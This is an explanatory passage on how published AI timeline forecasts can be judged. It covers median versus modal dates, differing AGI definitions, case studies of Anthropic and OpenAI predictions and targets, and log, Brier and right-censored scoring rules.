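# Accountability for published AI timeline predictions

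## What counts as a published AI timeline

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or have a stated effect on the world. This milestone is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work. Such forecasts are nearly as old as the field. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online chronology, starts with a 1950 paper in which Alan Turing looked ahead to 2000, and goes on to list forecasts from computer pioneers, conference surveys and company heads. Officials, investors and laboratory leaders now plan with such dates in mind, and when a date passes, people ask whether the forecaster was wrong and what should follow.

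Answering these questions requires care about what the author asserted. Journalists and readers reduce at least six kinds of statement to "AI by year X", and these can't all be wrong in the same way.

### Six kinds of statement

The simplest kind of published timeline is a date with no probability attached. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do". He was wrong, but readers can't tell how wrong because he didn't say how confident he was. People still forecast this way. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, ended its October 2026 list of predictions with "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on whether anyone will be able to grade that prediction, Lee (2026) points out that it is the only one on the list without a definition.

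A probability by a date carries more information. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave AI that could automate scientific research a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. These are points on one curve. The median date is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of having happened, so Karnofsky's was 2060. The modal year is the single year the forecaster thinks most likely. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives both for the same people and the same milestones. It is an explanatory post by the AI Futures Project, a small research group that revises its forecasts several times a year.

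That group is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed, dated scenario of how events might go. It is odd to hold someone to a scenario, because every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland grants that vague claims are more often true, but he thinks it is valuable to work out a specific hypothesis even when it is unlikely. He adds that the story's overall pace was close to the lead author's median forecast when the writing began.

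The last kind of published timeline is the company target. OpenAI has an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company may not meet it, according to the news site The Gentle Light. A target is a public statement of what a company is trying to do. Managers may have good reasons to set a target they privately think the company is unlikely to meet, so a missed target is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than a missed prediction.

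### One belief, three headlines

Median and mode cause the most confusion, and an invented forecast shows why. Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster gives some milestone a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of 2033, and thinks 2029 the likeliest single year. One set of numbers that fits is this:

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
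|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3% | 3% |
| 2027 | 7% | 10% |
| 2028 | 8% | 18% |
| 2029 | 9% | 27% |
| 2030 | 7% | 34% |
| 2031 | 6% | 40% |
| 2032 | 5% | 45% |
| 2033 | 5% | 50% |
| Later, or never | 50% in total, under 5% in any one year | |

A newspaper could report the same forecast as "Expert warns AI could arrive by 2027", "Expert names 2029 as likeliest year for AI" or "Expert puts AI at 2033". All three headlines match what the forecaster believes, though their dates span six years. The 2029 headline is probably the most misleading, because the forecaster sees only a 9% chance that the milestone will arrive that year and a 73% chance that 2029 will end without it.

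Let F(t) be the probability that the milestone has arrived by the end of year t. The median is the first year in which F(t) reaches 0.5, and the mode is the year in which F(t) − F(t−1) is largest. The mode usually comes earlier because the milestone can't arrive before today but could arrive very late or never, which skews the distribution toward later years. Moving some probability from 2040 to 2090 changes neither the median nor the mode, while moving some from 2031 to 2090 makes the median later without changing the mode.

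Forecasters who use a computer model can get a central date in two ways. They usually run the model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, then take the median result. They can also set every input to its own median and run the model once. AI Futures Project warns that the two dates sometimes differ significantly, so anyone recording a model's "central date" needs to check which method produced it.

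### The milestone matters as much as the date

Three terms dominate the public discussion. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whatever the system itself is like. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In January 2025 he forecast AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

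The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people at every task, and the median answer was 2047. When they asked when AI would fully automate human labour, it was 2116. Some of this 69-year gap may be reasonable, since a machine can be able to do a job long before anyone lets it. But an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours suspects in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that respondents may not have thought the questions through. Even people who study these definitions can use them inconsistently. Sarma and colleagues, whose text language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, describe the 2047 milestone in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task and in another as machines doing most professions as well as a typical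 human, which is a much lower bar.

The terms used in AI timelines can be sorted by the stage they describe. A capability can exist inside the company that built it, then spread into widely used products, and only later have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. Productivity gains from electricity in American factories trailed its adoption by two to four decades, though software spreads faster. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Other writers date later events. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, includes the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome and the point at which everyone is dead.

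Some forecasters have chosen narrower milestones than "AGI". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the "Automated Coder" as AI good enough that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Later updates from the group focus on the "Superhuman AI Researcher", which exists once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is a higher milestone, reached when AI beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks. These terms are clearer than "AGI", but the first two depend on what a company would choose if it had to, which an outsider may have trouble observing.

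### Accountable for what?

In their 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock treat it as the expectation of having to justify oneself to others, usually with consequences for those who can't. Forecasters may face only the demand for justification or only the consequences. They may have to explain a forecast but lose nothing if it fails, or they may lose money on a bet, or their reputation, without anyone asking how they arrived at the number.

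Tetlock also distinguishes process accountability, where others judge how a person reached a conclusion, from outcome accountability, where they judge how it turned out. Suppose the invented forecaster's milestone arrives in December 2027. Judged by outcome, someone who named 2027 on a hunch did better than someone who gave that date a 10% chance. Judged by process, the hunch deserves no credit, and the 10% may have been a sensible reading of the evidence available at the time. People who judge process can be misled by a well-written argument that doesn't make the forecast any more accurate. People who judge outcomes have to wait, possibly for decades, and will have only one event to go on, since AGI can arrive for the first time only once.

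In practice the two mix. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) conceded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a new estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research was unexpectedly high under their model. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive set of assumptions had given an acceleration that large less than a 4% chance. They responded to this intermediate result by publishing a list of hypotheses about where the model had gone wrong, although none of their main predicted dates had passed.

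All this assumes that outsiders have a forecast to examine. A forecast is private when its author keeps it from public view, and non-binding when its author does not accept it as something to be judged by. These are separate properties, though people tend to conflate them. Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from many people, has a public AGI question with resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding what counts as a yes. A researcher who seals a date and its criteria in an envelope for a colleague to open in 2032 has made a private but binding forecast. If a scientist tells a funder over dinner "2029, but don't quote me", the forecast is both private and non-binding.

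The last kind of prediction is a public remark that commits its speaker to very little. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told a magazine that AGI could come within two to three years. "It's soon," he said. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), he had said five to ten years in December 2025, and has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and economists pay attention. Free Press Journal notes that outlets disagree about what his earlier figures were. Hassabis defines AGI as AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His test is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, and he may well be happy for people to judge him by it. But he said only "could", gave a range of years and has no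 agreed judge, so his prediction is harder for outsiders to check than the sealed envelope, where they only have to wait.

### Who publishes timelines, and how far apart they are

Company heads, research groups, expert panels and forecasting platforms all publish timelines, and none of them is an obvious authority. 80,000 Hours observes that company leaders see the next generation of systems first but also have products to promote and money to raise. Academic AI researchers know the technology but have no particular training in forecasting. Forecasting platforms attract people with good records on near-term questions, but their accuracy may not carry over to something unprecedented.

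| Forecaster | Milestone | Latest date | When stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters | AGI, four-part definition | Median October 2032 | July 2026 |
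| LEAP expert panel, in Lee | AGI, strict definition | Median 2050 | June 2026 |

Some of these dates have conditions attached. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development, so a long enough pause would leave their forecast untested. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a standing panel of experts, and in its June 2026 write-up, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it gives 2050 as the median on condition that AGI arrives before 2100 at all. The median panelist put the chance of that at 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. (This is rough, because medians from separate questions don't multiply exactly.)

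Sarma and colleagues argue that a platform such as Metaculus has to pick something checkable, which narrows the target and probably makes its dates too early as forecasts of AGI in the broad sense. 80,000 Hours thinks the Metaculus definition could make the date too late, because it includes robotics, which lags, or too early, because it omits the ability to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas.

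Differences in definition almost certainly don't explain the whole spread. LEAP's AGI, as Lee summarises it, outperforms a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost. That is, if anything, an easier target than Top-Expert-Dominating AI, yet the LEAP panel's median is more than two decades after the year by which Lifland's group gives the harder target roughly even odds. Some of the gap comes from timing. The panel answered in April and May 2026. Lifland's group wrote after METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. That estimate helped move Lifland's own median for the Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

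Recent forecasting errors also slightly favour the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions) had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But eighteen months is a short test for forecasts that run to 2050, and people who look at the same evidence still disagree. thezvi, who had read the METR report and thought the shift towards earlier dates was in the right direction, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

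## How to decide whether a prediction was missed

Some disagreements about timelines should end when the predicted dates pass, but they often continue because the forecaster never specified what would count as being wrong. A prediction needs a milestone, a deadline, a probability, a measure and a judge before anyone can fairly call it missed. The probability matters because a forecaster who gave an event a 10% chance hasn't missed if it doesn't happen. The measure must distinguish the milestone from things that only resemble it. The judge needs access to the evidence and should preferably have no stake in the answer.

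Most public claims state little more than a milestone and a deadline, so readers decide afterwards what counts as meeting them. Critics tend to choose strict readings and defenders generous ones. Two claims from Anthropic and one from OpenAI show how much the verdict can depend on the reading chosen.

### Ninety per cent of the code

At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said of a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" that "we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code" (transcript of *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*).

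The deadline for Amodei's 90% claim was September 2025 at the latest. He introduced the claim with "I think", which suggests he considered it more likely than not, but he gave no number. The twelve-month claim can't be missed, because he used the word "may". He also didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. The interviewer had asked about jobs, and Amodei added at once that programmers would still have to specify the overall design, make new code work with other people's and judge whether it was secure. He didn't predict that programmers would be out of work by the autumn, so their still having jobs then doesn't make it a miss.

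If he meant everyone's code, he was far off. After the six months were up, The Information, a technology news outlet, asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, whether the prediction had come true. Claude cited industry surveys, estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20–25% of the code that reached production, and graded the prediction F. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence for exact figures, but the true share would have to be more than double the higher estimate for the prediction to be correct.

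Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, chose what he considered a charitable reading, that Amodei meant code at Anthropic. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written a little over seven months after the prediction, he drew on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. He estimated that AI had written something like 50% of merged code, which is code added to a code base that colleagues use or that the company might deploy. On a minority of teams the share was around 90%. He thought the company-wide share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one counts everything at all useful, including scripts run once and thrown away. But he doubted that most listeners had throwaway scripts in mind, so he judged the claim false.

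Amodei's own assessment changed within a single conversation. Redwood Research quotes him telling Salesforce chief Marc Benioff that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was so "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Journalists reported the first answer. About a month earlier, he had given the share as "70, 80, 90%", a range in which the prediction could be either wrong or right. These statements bothered Greenblatt more than the prediction itself. He concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks, even on simple factual questions, without something more official to support them.

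Other graders disagree about what to count. jessicata, who evaluates AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, marked the claim "False in the relevant sense" and added that the number of lines was not a relevant metric. A commenter objected that lines are a fairly natural measure of the amount of code, and guessed from the context that Amodei meant something like 90% of economically useful code. The commenter also doubted that Greenblatt's reading was charitable. Companies doing routine work with a lot of boilerplate might well use AI for a larger share of their code than a company building something new, although Anthropic has its own reasons to use its product heavily.

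AI's share of Anthropic's code kept rising after the deadline. In January 2026 a company spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70–90%, and the engineer who runs its coding product put his own share at 100% (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). The most careful figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Anthropic's leaders had been quoting "90% or more", and a footnote explains that their number includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only merged lines. The 80% is probably an underestimate, because the company can't trace every line Claude writes and other software generated some of the remainder automatically.

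Judged by merged code at Anthropic, Amodei missed his deadline. Eight months after the deadline, the share was close to 90% and may have passed it. Greenblatt had guessed that the milestone would take 9 to 15 months in all, and May 2026 was the fourteenth month. He also estimated that if Amodei had meant about a 65% chance within six months, their disagreement would have earned Greenblatt a little over one bit of credit. (A forecaster gains one bit on a rival by giving what actually happened twice the probability the rival gave it.) That is a fairly modest loss for Amodei. Anyone who expected little to change was much further off, because the share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic. However, outsiders couldn't have known that starting share in March 2025, and they had to wait more than a year for a figure with a stated method.

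Even if the prediction had clearly come true, it would have meant less than many listeners assumed. AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of low-value code, which raises the share of code written by AI without raising useful output by much. In autumn 2025, AI was probably already writing a majority of Anthropic's committed code, but employees reported that it made them only 20–40% faster, according to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, also by Greenblatt.

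### Six wordings of one date

In March 2025 Anthropic also gave a date for "powerful AI". In its advice to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a national AI plan, the company defined this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use any interface open to someone working at a computer, can work through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, and can control laboratory and factory equipment through digital connections (Anthropic, 2025).

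The submission and its summary on Anthropic's website make different predictions. According to the submission, powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the summary, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this to an essay in which Amodei had been more cautious. More recently, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI systems with more computing power, continue "for only a year or two longer".

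| Where and when | Wording | What would count as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026", or take much longer | Nothing |
| White House submission, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Nothing |
| The same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | No powerful AI by January 2029 |
| Website summary, March 2025 | "we expect" it in "late 2026 or early 2027" | No powerful AI by about the middle of 2027 |
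| Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations, March 2025 | Two, three or "maybe four years", with "70 or 80 percent confidence" | No powerful AI by March 2029, as evidence against him |
| Amodei's essay, June 2026 | "likely" if scaling laws hold for another year or two | No powerful AI by June 2028, if the scaling laws have held |

Anthropic has worded its prediction in different ways, so it can cite the website if powerful AI arrives in February 2027 and still point to the word "could" if it arrives in 2030. This is probably unintentional, since different people draft submissions, summaries and essays. But a reader who wants to hold Anthropic to the date has to choose one wording. Greenblatt chose the website's, which is the easiest to test.

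### Greenblatt's test

In his Redwood Research post on the date, he begins with the definition. He argues that AI fitting Anthropic's description, which Amodei sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", could fully or almost fully automate AI research and development. It could do the same for the remote part of scientific research at any one company or laboratory in most of the relevant fields. It could also do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though there might not be enough computing power to do them all at once. He treats automating AI research as the minimum, partly because employees of AI companies could judge fairly easily whether it had happened.

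Some people read the definition less strictly. One commenter on jessicata's list of predictions takes Anthropic to claim only that AI will do tasks that would take a Nobel Prize winner hours, days or perhaps weeks. Discoveries that win the prize take years, so a system could pass this test and still be far from able to run a research programme. Greenblatt considered another weaker reading, in which AI could do any single job but a whole company would still need people. He rejected it because it doesn't fit the phrase "country of geniuses", and invited anyone who thought he had misread the prediction to correct him.

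Greenblatt takes "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year. To be generous, he allows the first half, and would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously lacked these abilities at the start of July 2027. He finds the probability harder to interpret, since "we expect" sounds to him like more than 50%, while "could" and a remark that things were "pretty well on track" sound more like a substantial chance, perhaps above 25%. He settles on about 50%, and notes that a well-calibrated forecaster's 50% forecasts will often fail.

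His own estimate was 6%. He relied mainly on METR's time horizon, which measures how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time. In autumn 2025 the long-run trend pointed to about 16 hours by the end of 2026. He expected AI to do worse on real work inside companies than on METR's tasks, which are easy to check. METR also compares AI with good engineers, while full automation requires AI to beat the best engineers at the hardest tasks. AI would then still need to gain some remaining awkward skills before engineering was automated, and powerful AI would follow perhaps one to four years later.

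He took seriously the counterargument that AI might fully automate software engineering within another eighteen months, since in the previous eighteen it had gone from barely able to do the work on its own to fairly good at it. This made him less certain of the trend, and he gave a 15% chance that AI would be making company engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026. But even if AI had fully automated engineering by then, he thought powerful AI probably would not arrive by early 2027.

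### The checks for 2026

Waiting until July 2027 to judge the prediction is unsatisfactory if it is false, and worse if it is true. As far as Greenblatt knew, Anthropic had offered nothing that could be checked sooner apart from the remarks about code, so he built a schedule for the company. He started from the AI 2027 scenario, which by his reading reaches the equivalent of powerful AI in September 2027, and judged that real progress in October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025. The scenario takes 27 months to get from that point to powerful AI. Anthropic's date, which he took as March 2027, was only 17 months after October 2025. He therefore shortened the scenario's intervals to about 60% of their length (17/27 ≈ 0.63).

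| Date | Speed of research engineers | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times normal | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day; people write very little code by hand |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Usually completes tasks of many months, and 90% of those that take a few weeks |
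| December 2026 | – | Does all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Does all or nearly all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

Anthropic never endorsed this schedule. It assumes fairly smooth progress, so someone who expects a sudden breakthrough in early 2027 could fail every check and still be right. But it is the best available account of what the world would have to look like in the period before Anthropic's date.

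AI seems to have passed the March check on task length. In June 2026 Anthropic reported METR's finding that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, about the longest METR can measure with its current tasks. Greenblatt's rule of thumb halves METR's figure to estimate performance on real engineering work inside a company. That gives at least eight hours, or one working day. Anthropic's staff already had the model in March.

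The June check is much further from being met. Two weeks of work is about 80 hours, so by the same rule METR would have to find a horizon of about 160 hours, ten times what it can measure. In June, Anthropic wrote that, if the trend holds, AI could do tasks lasting days later in 2026 and tasks lasting weeks in 2027. By this estimate, AI would pass Greenblatt's June check at least half a year late, and the September check, which requires tasks of many months, later still. In one more impressive anecdote, Claude made over 800 fixes in April that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years, but these were separate jobs, and the schedule requires single long ones.

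Anthropic looks ahead of schedule if judged by the speed of its engineers. In March 2026 it polled 130 employees across its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. This is more than double the March figure in the table and also above the June figure. The company thinks the true effect was somewhat smaller, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Output also isn't quite what Greenblatt was measuring. His "1.8 times" means that AI is worth as much to the company as having all its research engineers work 1.8 times as fast, including at design and in meetings. But even if the self-reported figure were twice the true one, Anthropic would still be ahead of the March figure.

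However, Anthropic's date depends on AI progress, which doesn't speed up as much as engineers do. Greenblatt estimates that engineers working ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster. One reason Anthropic gives for such a gap is that the slower parts of a process limit its overall speed, and human code review has become a bottleneck at the company. Accordingly, the published figures are smaller the closer they come to measuring AI progress. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The poll's figure was four times the output, and METR later estimated that Anthropic's AI progress was only about twice the historical rate.

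That doubling is still more than Greenblatt's rule would predict from engineers ten times as fast, so either AI helps research more than he thought or something else, such as more computing power, is contributing. He was also too cautious about task length. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the March row of the table, but AI reached that level at least half a year early. He wrote in his Redwood Research post that if results fell between his forecast and the schedule, he would move towards earlier dates and Anthropic should probably move towards later ones.

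Anthropic has in effect done so, without setting a new date. Counted from June 2026, Amodei's "year or two" means mid-2027 to mid-2028, and only the start of that range meets Greenblatt's cut-off. That same month, Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" about AI that can design and build its own successor. It reported that Claude was still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue. It thought AI development was probably heading for a period in which people still set the direction of research and judge its results. AI that needed people for that work would fail even the minimum of Greenblatt's test.

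The prediction isn't false yet, and people may still disagree about it in July 2027. Anthropic predicted only that powerful AI would exist, so an unreleased system would count. Greenblatt expects strong public evidence to appear soon after any such system does, but he concedes that a company could keep one to itself for a while, in which case only that company's employees could judge the prediction.

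### A target the company marked itself

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced two goals: an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Presenting the plan, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said, "These particular dates, we absolutely may be quite wrong about them," as quoted by Redwood Research, but added that the company does plan and organise its work around them. Greenblatt couldn't tell how confident OpenAI was, or how far the dates were predictions rather than ambitious goals.

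On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern goal. It defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and "people still set our research priorities". However, Help Net Security (2026) reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that a person still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

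This doesn't refute the claim. Human interns need help too, and OpenAI hadn't promised a system that works alone. But four to eight hours is much shorter than "a few days", and people presumably have to step in at least as often on longer tasks. "Under human direction" also sets no limit on the help, so OpenAI could have used the phrase even if people had intervened in 90% of the successful tasks. An outsider would want to know what limit, if any, OpenAI had set before it saw the results, and whether it had also fixed the rest of the definition by then.

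OpenAI chose the goal, made the measurements and announced the result. It has reasons to call a borderline case a success, because it wants to impress investors and motivate staff. It may also be right, since it has better access to its systems than anyone outside. Outsiders had slightly more evidence on Amodei's claim about code, because Greenblatt could compare several public statements and talk to employees. His figure was still approximate, and he warned that small changes in what one counts could make a big difference.

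Calling the date a goal also gives OpenAI an advantage a forecaster wouldn't have. If September had passed without an intern, the company could have said that it was only aiming for one and that Pachocki had warned everyone. Now that it has declared success, people can cite the date as evidence that OpenAI predicts its own progress well, and they may give March 2028 more credence. Missed targets should therefore count in its forecasting record too.

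The March 2028 goal is still open, and "automated AI researcher" could turn out to be as loosely defined as "intern". The biggest uncertainty is probably whether people may still choose what to work on, as they do for the intern. If so, OpenAI could reach its goal with a system that carries out other people's ideas very well. Otherwise, the system needs the kind of judgement that Anthropic reported in June 2026 its own models still lacked.

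## What a passed date says about the forecaster

A forecaster who gave a milestone a 50% chance by some date should lose some trust if the date passes and everyone agrees that the milestone hasn't arrived. People tend to say either that the forecaster was wrong or that nobody can be wrong about a 50% chance, but both answers are too simple. A reader can estimate how much trust the forecaster should lose, and it is probably less than most critics assume if the forecaster's probabilities are spread over many years.

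### Three quiet years

Suppose forecaster A's median date is three years away and forecaster B's is twenty. For simplicity, suppose each also thinks the milestone has the same chance of arriving every year until it arrives. A then puts that yearly chance at about 20.6%, and B puts it at about 3.4%.

Statisticians call the probability that something still hasn't happened after t years its survival probability, S(t). If F(t) is the probability that it has happened by then, S(t) = 1 − F(t). A's survival probability halves every three years, so it is 0.5^(t/3), while B's halves every twenty years and is 0.5^(t/20).

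Suppose three years pass and nothing arrives. A gave this a probability of 50%, and B gave it 0.5^(3/20), or about 90%, so the likelihood ratio is 1.8 to 1 in B's favour. Readers update by multiplying their earlier odds by this ratio. Someone who thought A and B equally likely to be right should now give B 64% and A 36%. A reader who favoured A by three to one should still favour A, but by about 1.7 to one.

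| What happens | A's probability | B's probability | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing by the end of year 3 | 50% | 90% | 1.8 to 1 for B |
| Nothing by the end of year 9 | 12.5% | 73% | 5.9 to 1 for B |
| Arrival some time in the first three years | 50% | 10% | 5.1 to 1 for A |
| Arrival during the third year | 13% | 3% | 4.1 to 1 for A |

If the milestone arrives exactly at the three-year mark, the evidence favours A by about 3.7 to 1. Provided it hasn't happened yet, A thinks arrival at any given moment is 20/3, or about 6.7, times as likely as B does. But the three years without the milestone favoured B by a factor of 1.8, and 6.7 divided by 1.8 is about 3.7.

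By the same calculation, A trails B by 5.9 to 1 at year nine, six years past the original median. If the milestone arrived the next day, the factor of 6.7 would put A slightly ahead again. Arrival favours B only if it comes after about nine years and eight months, long after many people would have dismissed A.

A likelihood ratio also depends on who the forecaster is compared with. A third person whose median was one year away would have given only a 12.5% probability to three years passing without the predicted event. Those three years therefore favour A over this person by four to one, even though they favour B over A.

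### The logarithmic and Brier scores

Scoring rules turn this kind of comparison into a number for each forecaster. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better for both. Applied to the question "Will it arrive within three years?", they give:

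| Outcome at year 3 | A's log score | B's log score | A's Brier score | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It hasn't arrived | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| It has arrived | 0.69 | 2.32 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

A said 50%, so A gets the same score whatever happens. B scores very well if nothing arrives and badly if something does. The difference between their log scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio (0.69 − 0.10 = 0.59 = ln 1.8), so the two measures give the same information about who did better.

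The Brier and log scoring rules differ most in how they treat near-certainty. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost identical, at 0.98 and 1.00, but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. A forecaster who gave it 0% gets an infinitely bad log score, which no later success can offset.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the probability is p and states q has an expected score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². Its slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, at q = p.

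A rule can look just as reasonable and fail this test. Suppose a judge penalized forecasters by the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, without squaring it. Someone who believes 30% and says so would expect a penalty of 0.42 (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3), but only 0.30 if they said 0%. The rule would therefore reward forecasters for hiding their doubts.

### Scoring a date before the event

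Someone who judges an AGI forecast today doesn't know when AGI will arrive. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored. *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis* (Yanagisawa, 2023) defines this as knowing only that the event had not happened up to a certain time. Doctors have the same problem with patients still alive when a study ends.

Weather forecasters also have to score predictions of events that haven't happened yet. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) studied forecasts of when a river would next pass a flood level. The forecasts covered seven days, and more than 81% of the time the river didn't reach even the minor flood level in that period. One of the rules they recommend is a version of the log score. If the event has happened, the score is the negative logarithm of the probability density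 at that moment (roughly, how much probability the forecaster put there per unit of time). If it hasn't, the score is the negative logarithm of the survival probability. If the milestone hasn't happened by year three, A scores 0.69 and B 0.10, as before. If it happens exactly then, A scores 2.16 and B 3.47. The gap of 1.31 is the logarithm of 3.7, the ratio of A's probability density to B's at that moment.

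*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) explains that the general idea is to cut the forecast off where the observation ends. The judge combines everything the forecaster said about later dates into a single outcome, "not yet", and scores that. Two forecasters who agree about the next three years but disagree about whether AGI will come in 2040 or never should therefore get the same score at year three.

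Scoring only the predictions whose events have happened rewards people for being too early. Taggart and colleagues show this by simulating 10,000 products that eventually break. One simulated forecaster has excellent information and uses it correctly. Another has the same information but always expects products to break too soon. After four months, about 21% of the products had broken, and when the researchers scored only those, the forecaster with the early bias did better. The products that would have exposed the bias were still working, so they were left out of the scoring.

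Even a proper scoring rule can mislead a judge who is choosing between two imperfect forecasters. The simulation also included one forecaster who had less information but used it correctly, and another who had excellent information but always overestimated how long products would last. The researchers scored them by adding up the Brier scores for every possible deadline. The forecaster with the late bias was ahead when the evaluation ended at six months and behind when it ended at twelve. The best forecaster was ahead both times. A proper rule guarantees that the right forecast wins on average, but it doesn't determine which of two flawed forecasts is better, and AI forecasters are presumably all flawed.

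Many people publish one date instead of a full set of probabilities. If the date is a median, a judge can score it fairly by counting how many years overdue it is so far. At year five, A's original median is two years overdue and B's isn't overdue. Taggart and colleagues prove that no similar method works for an average date, because the average depends on how the forecaster spread probability over years that nobody has seen yet. The modal year is also a poor basis for judging a forecaster, because even an honest forecaster expects to miss it when the probability is spread over many years.

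### Medians that keep receding

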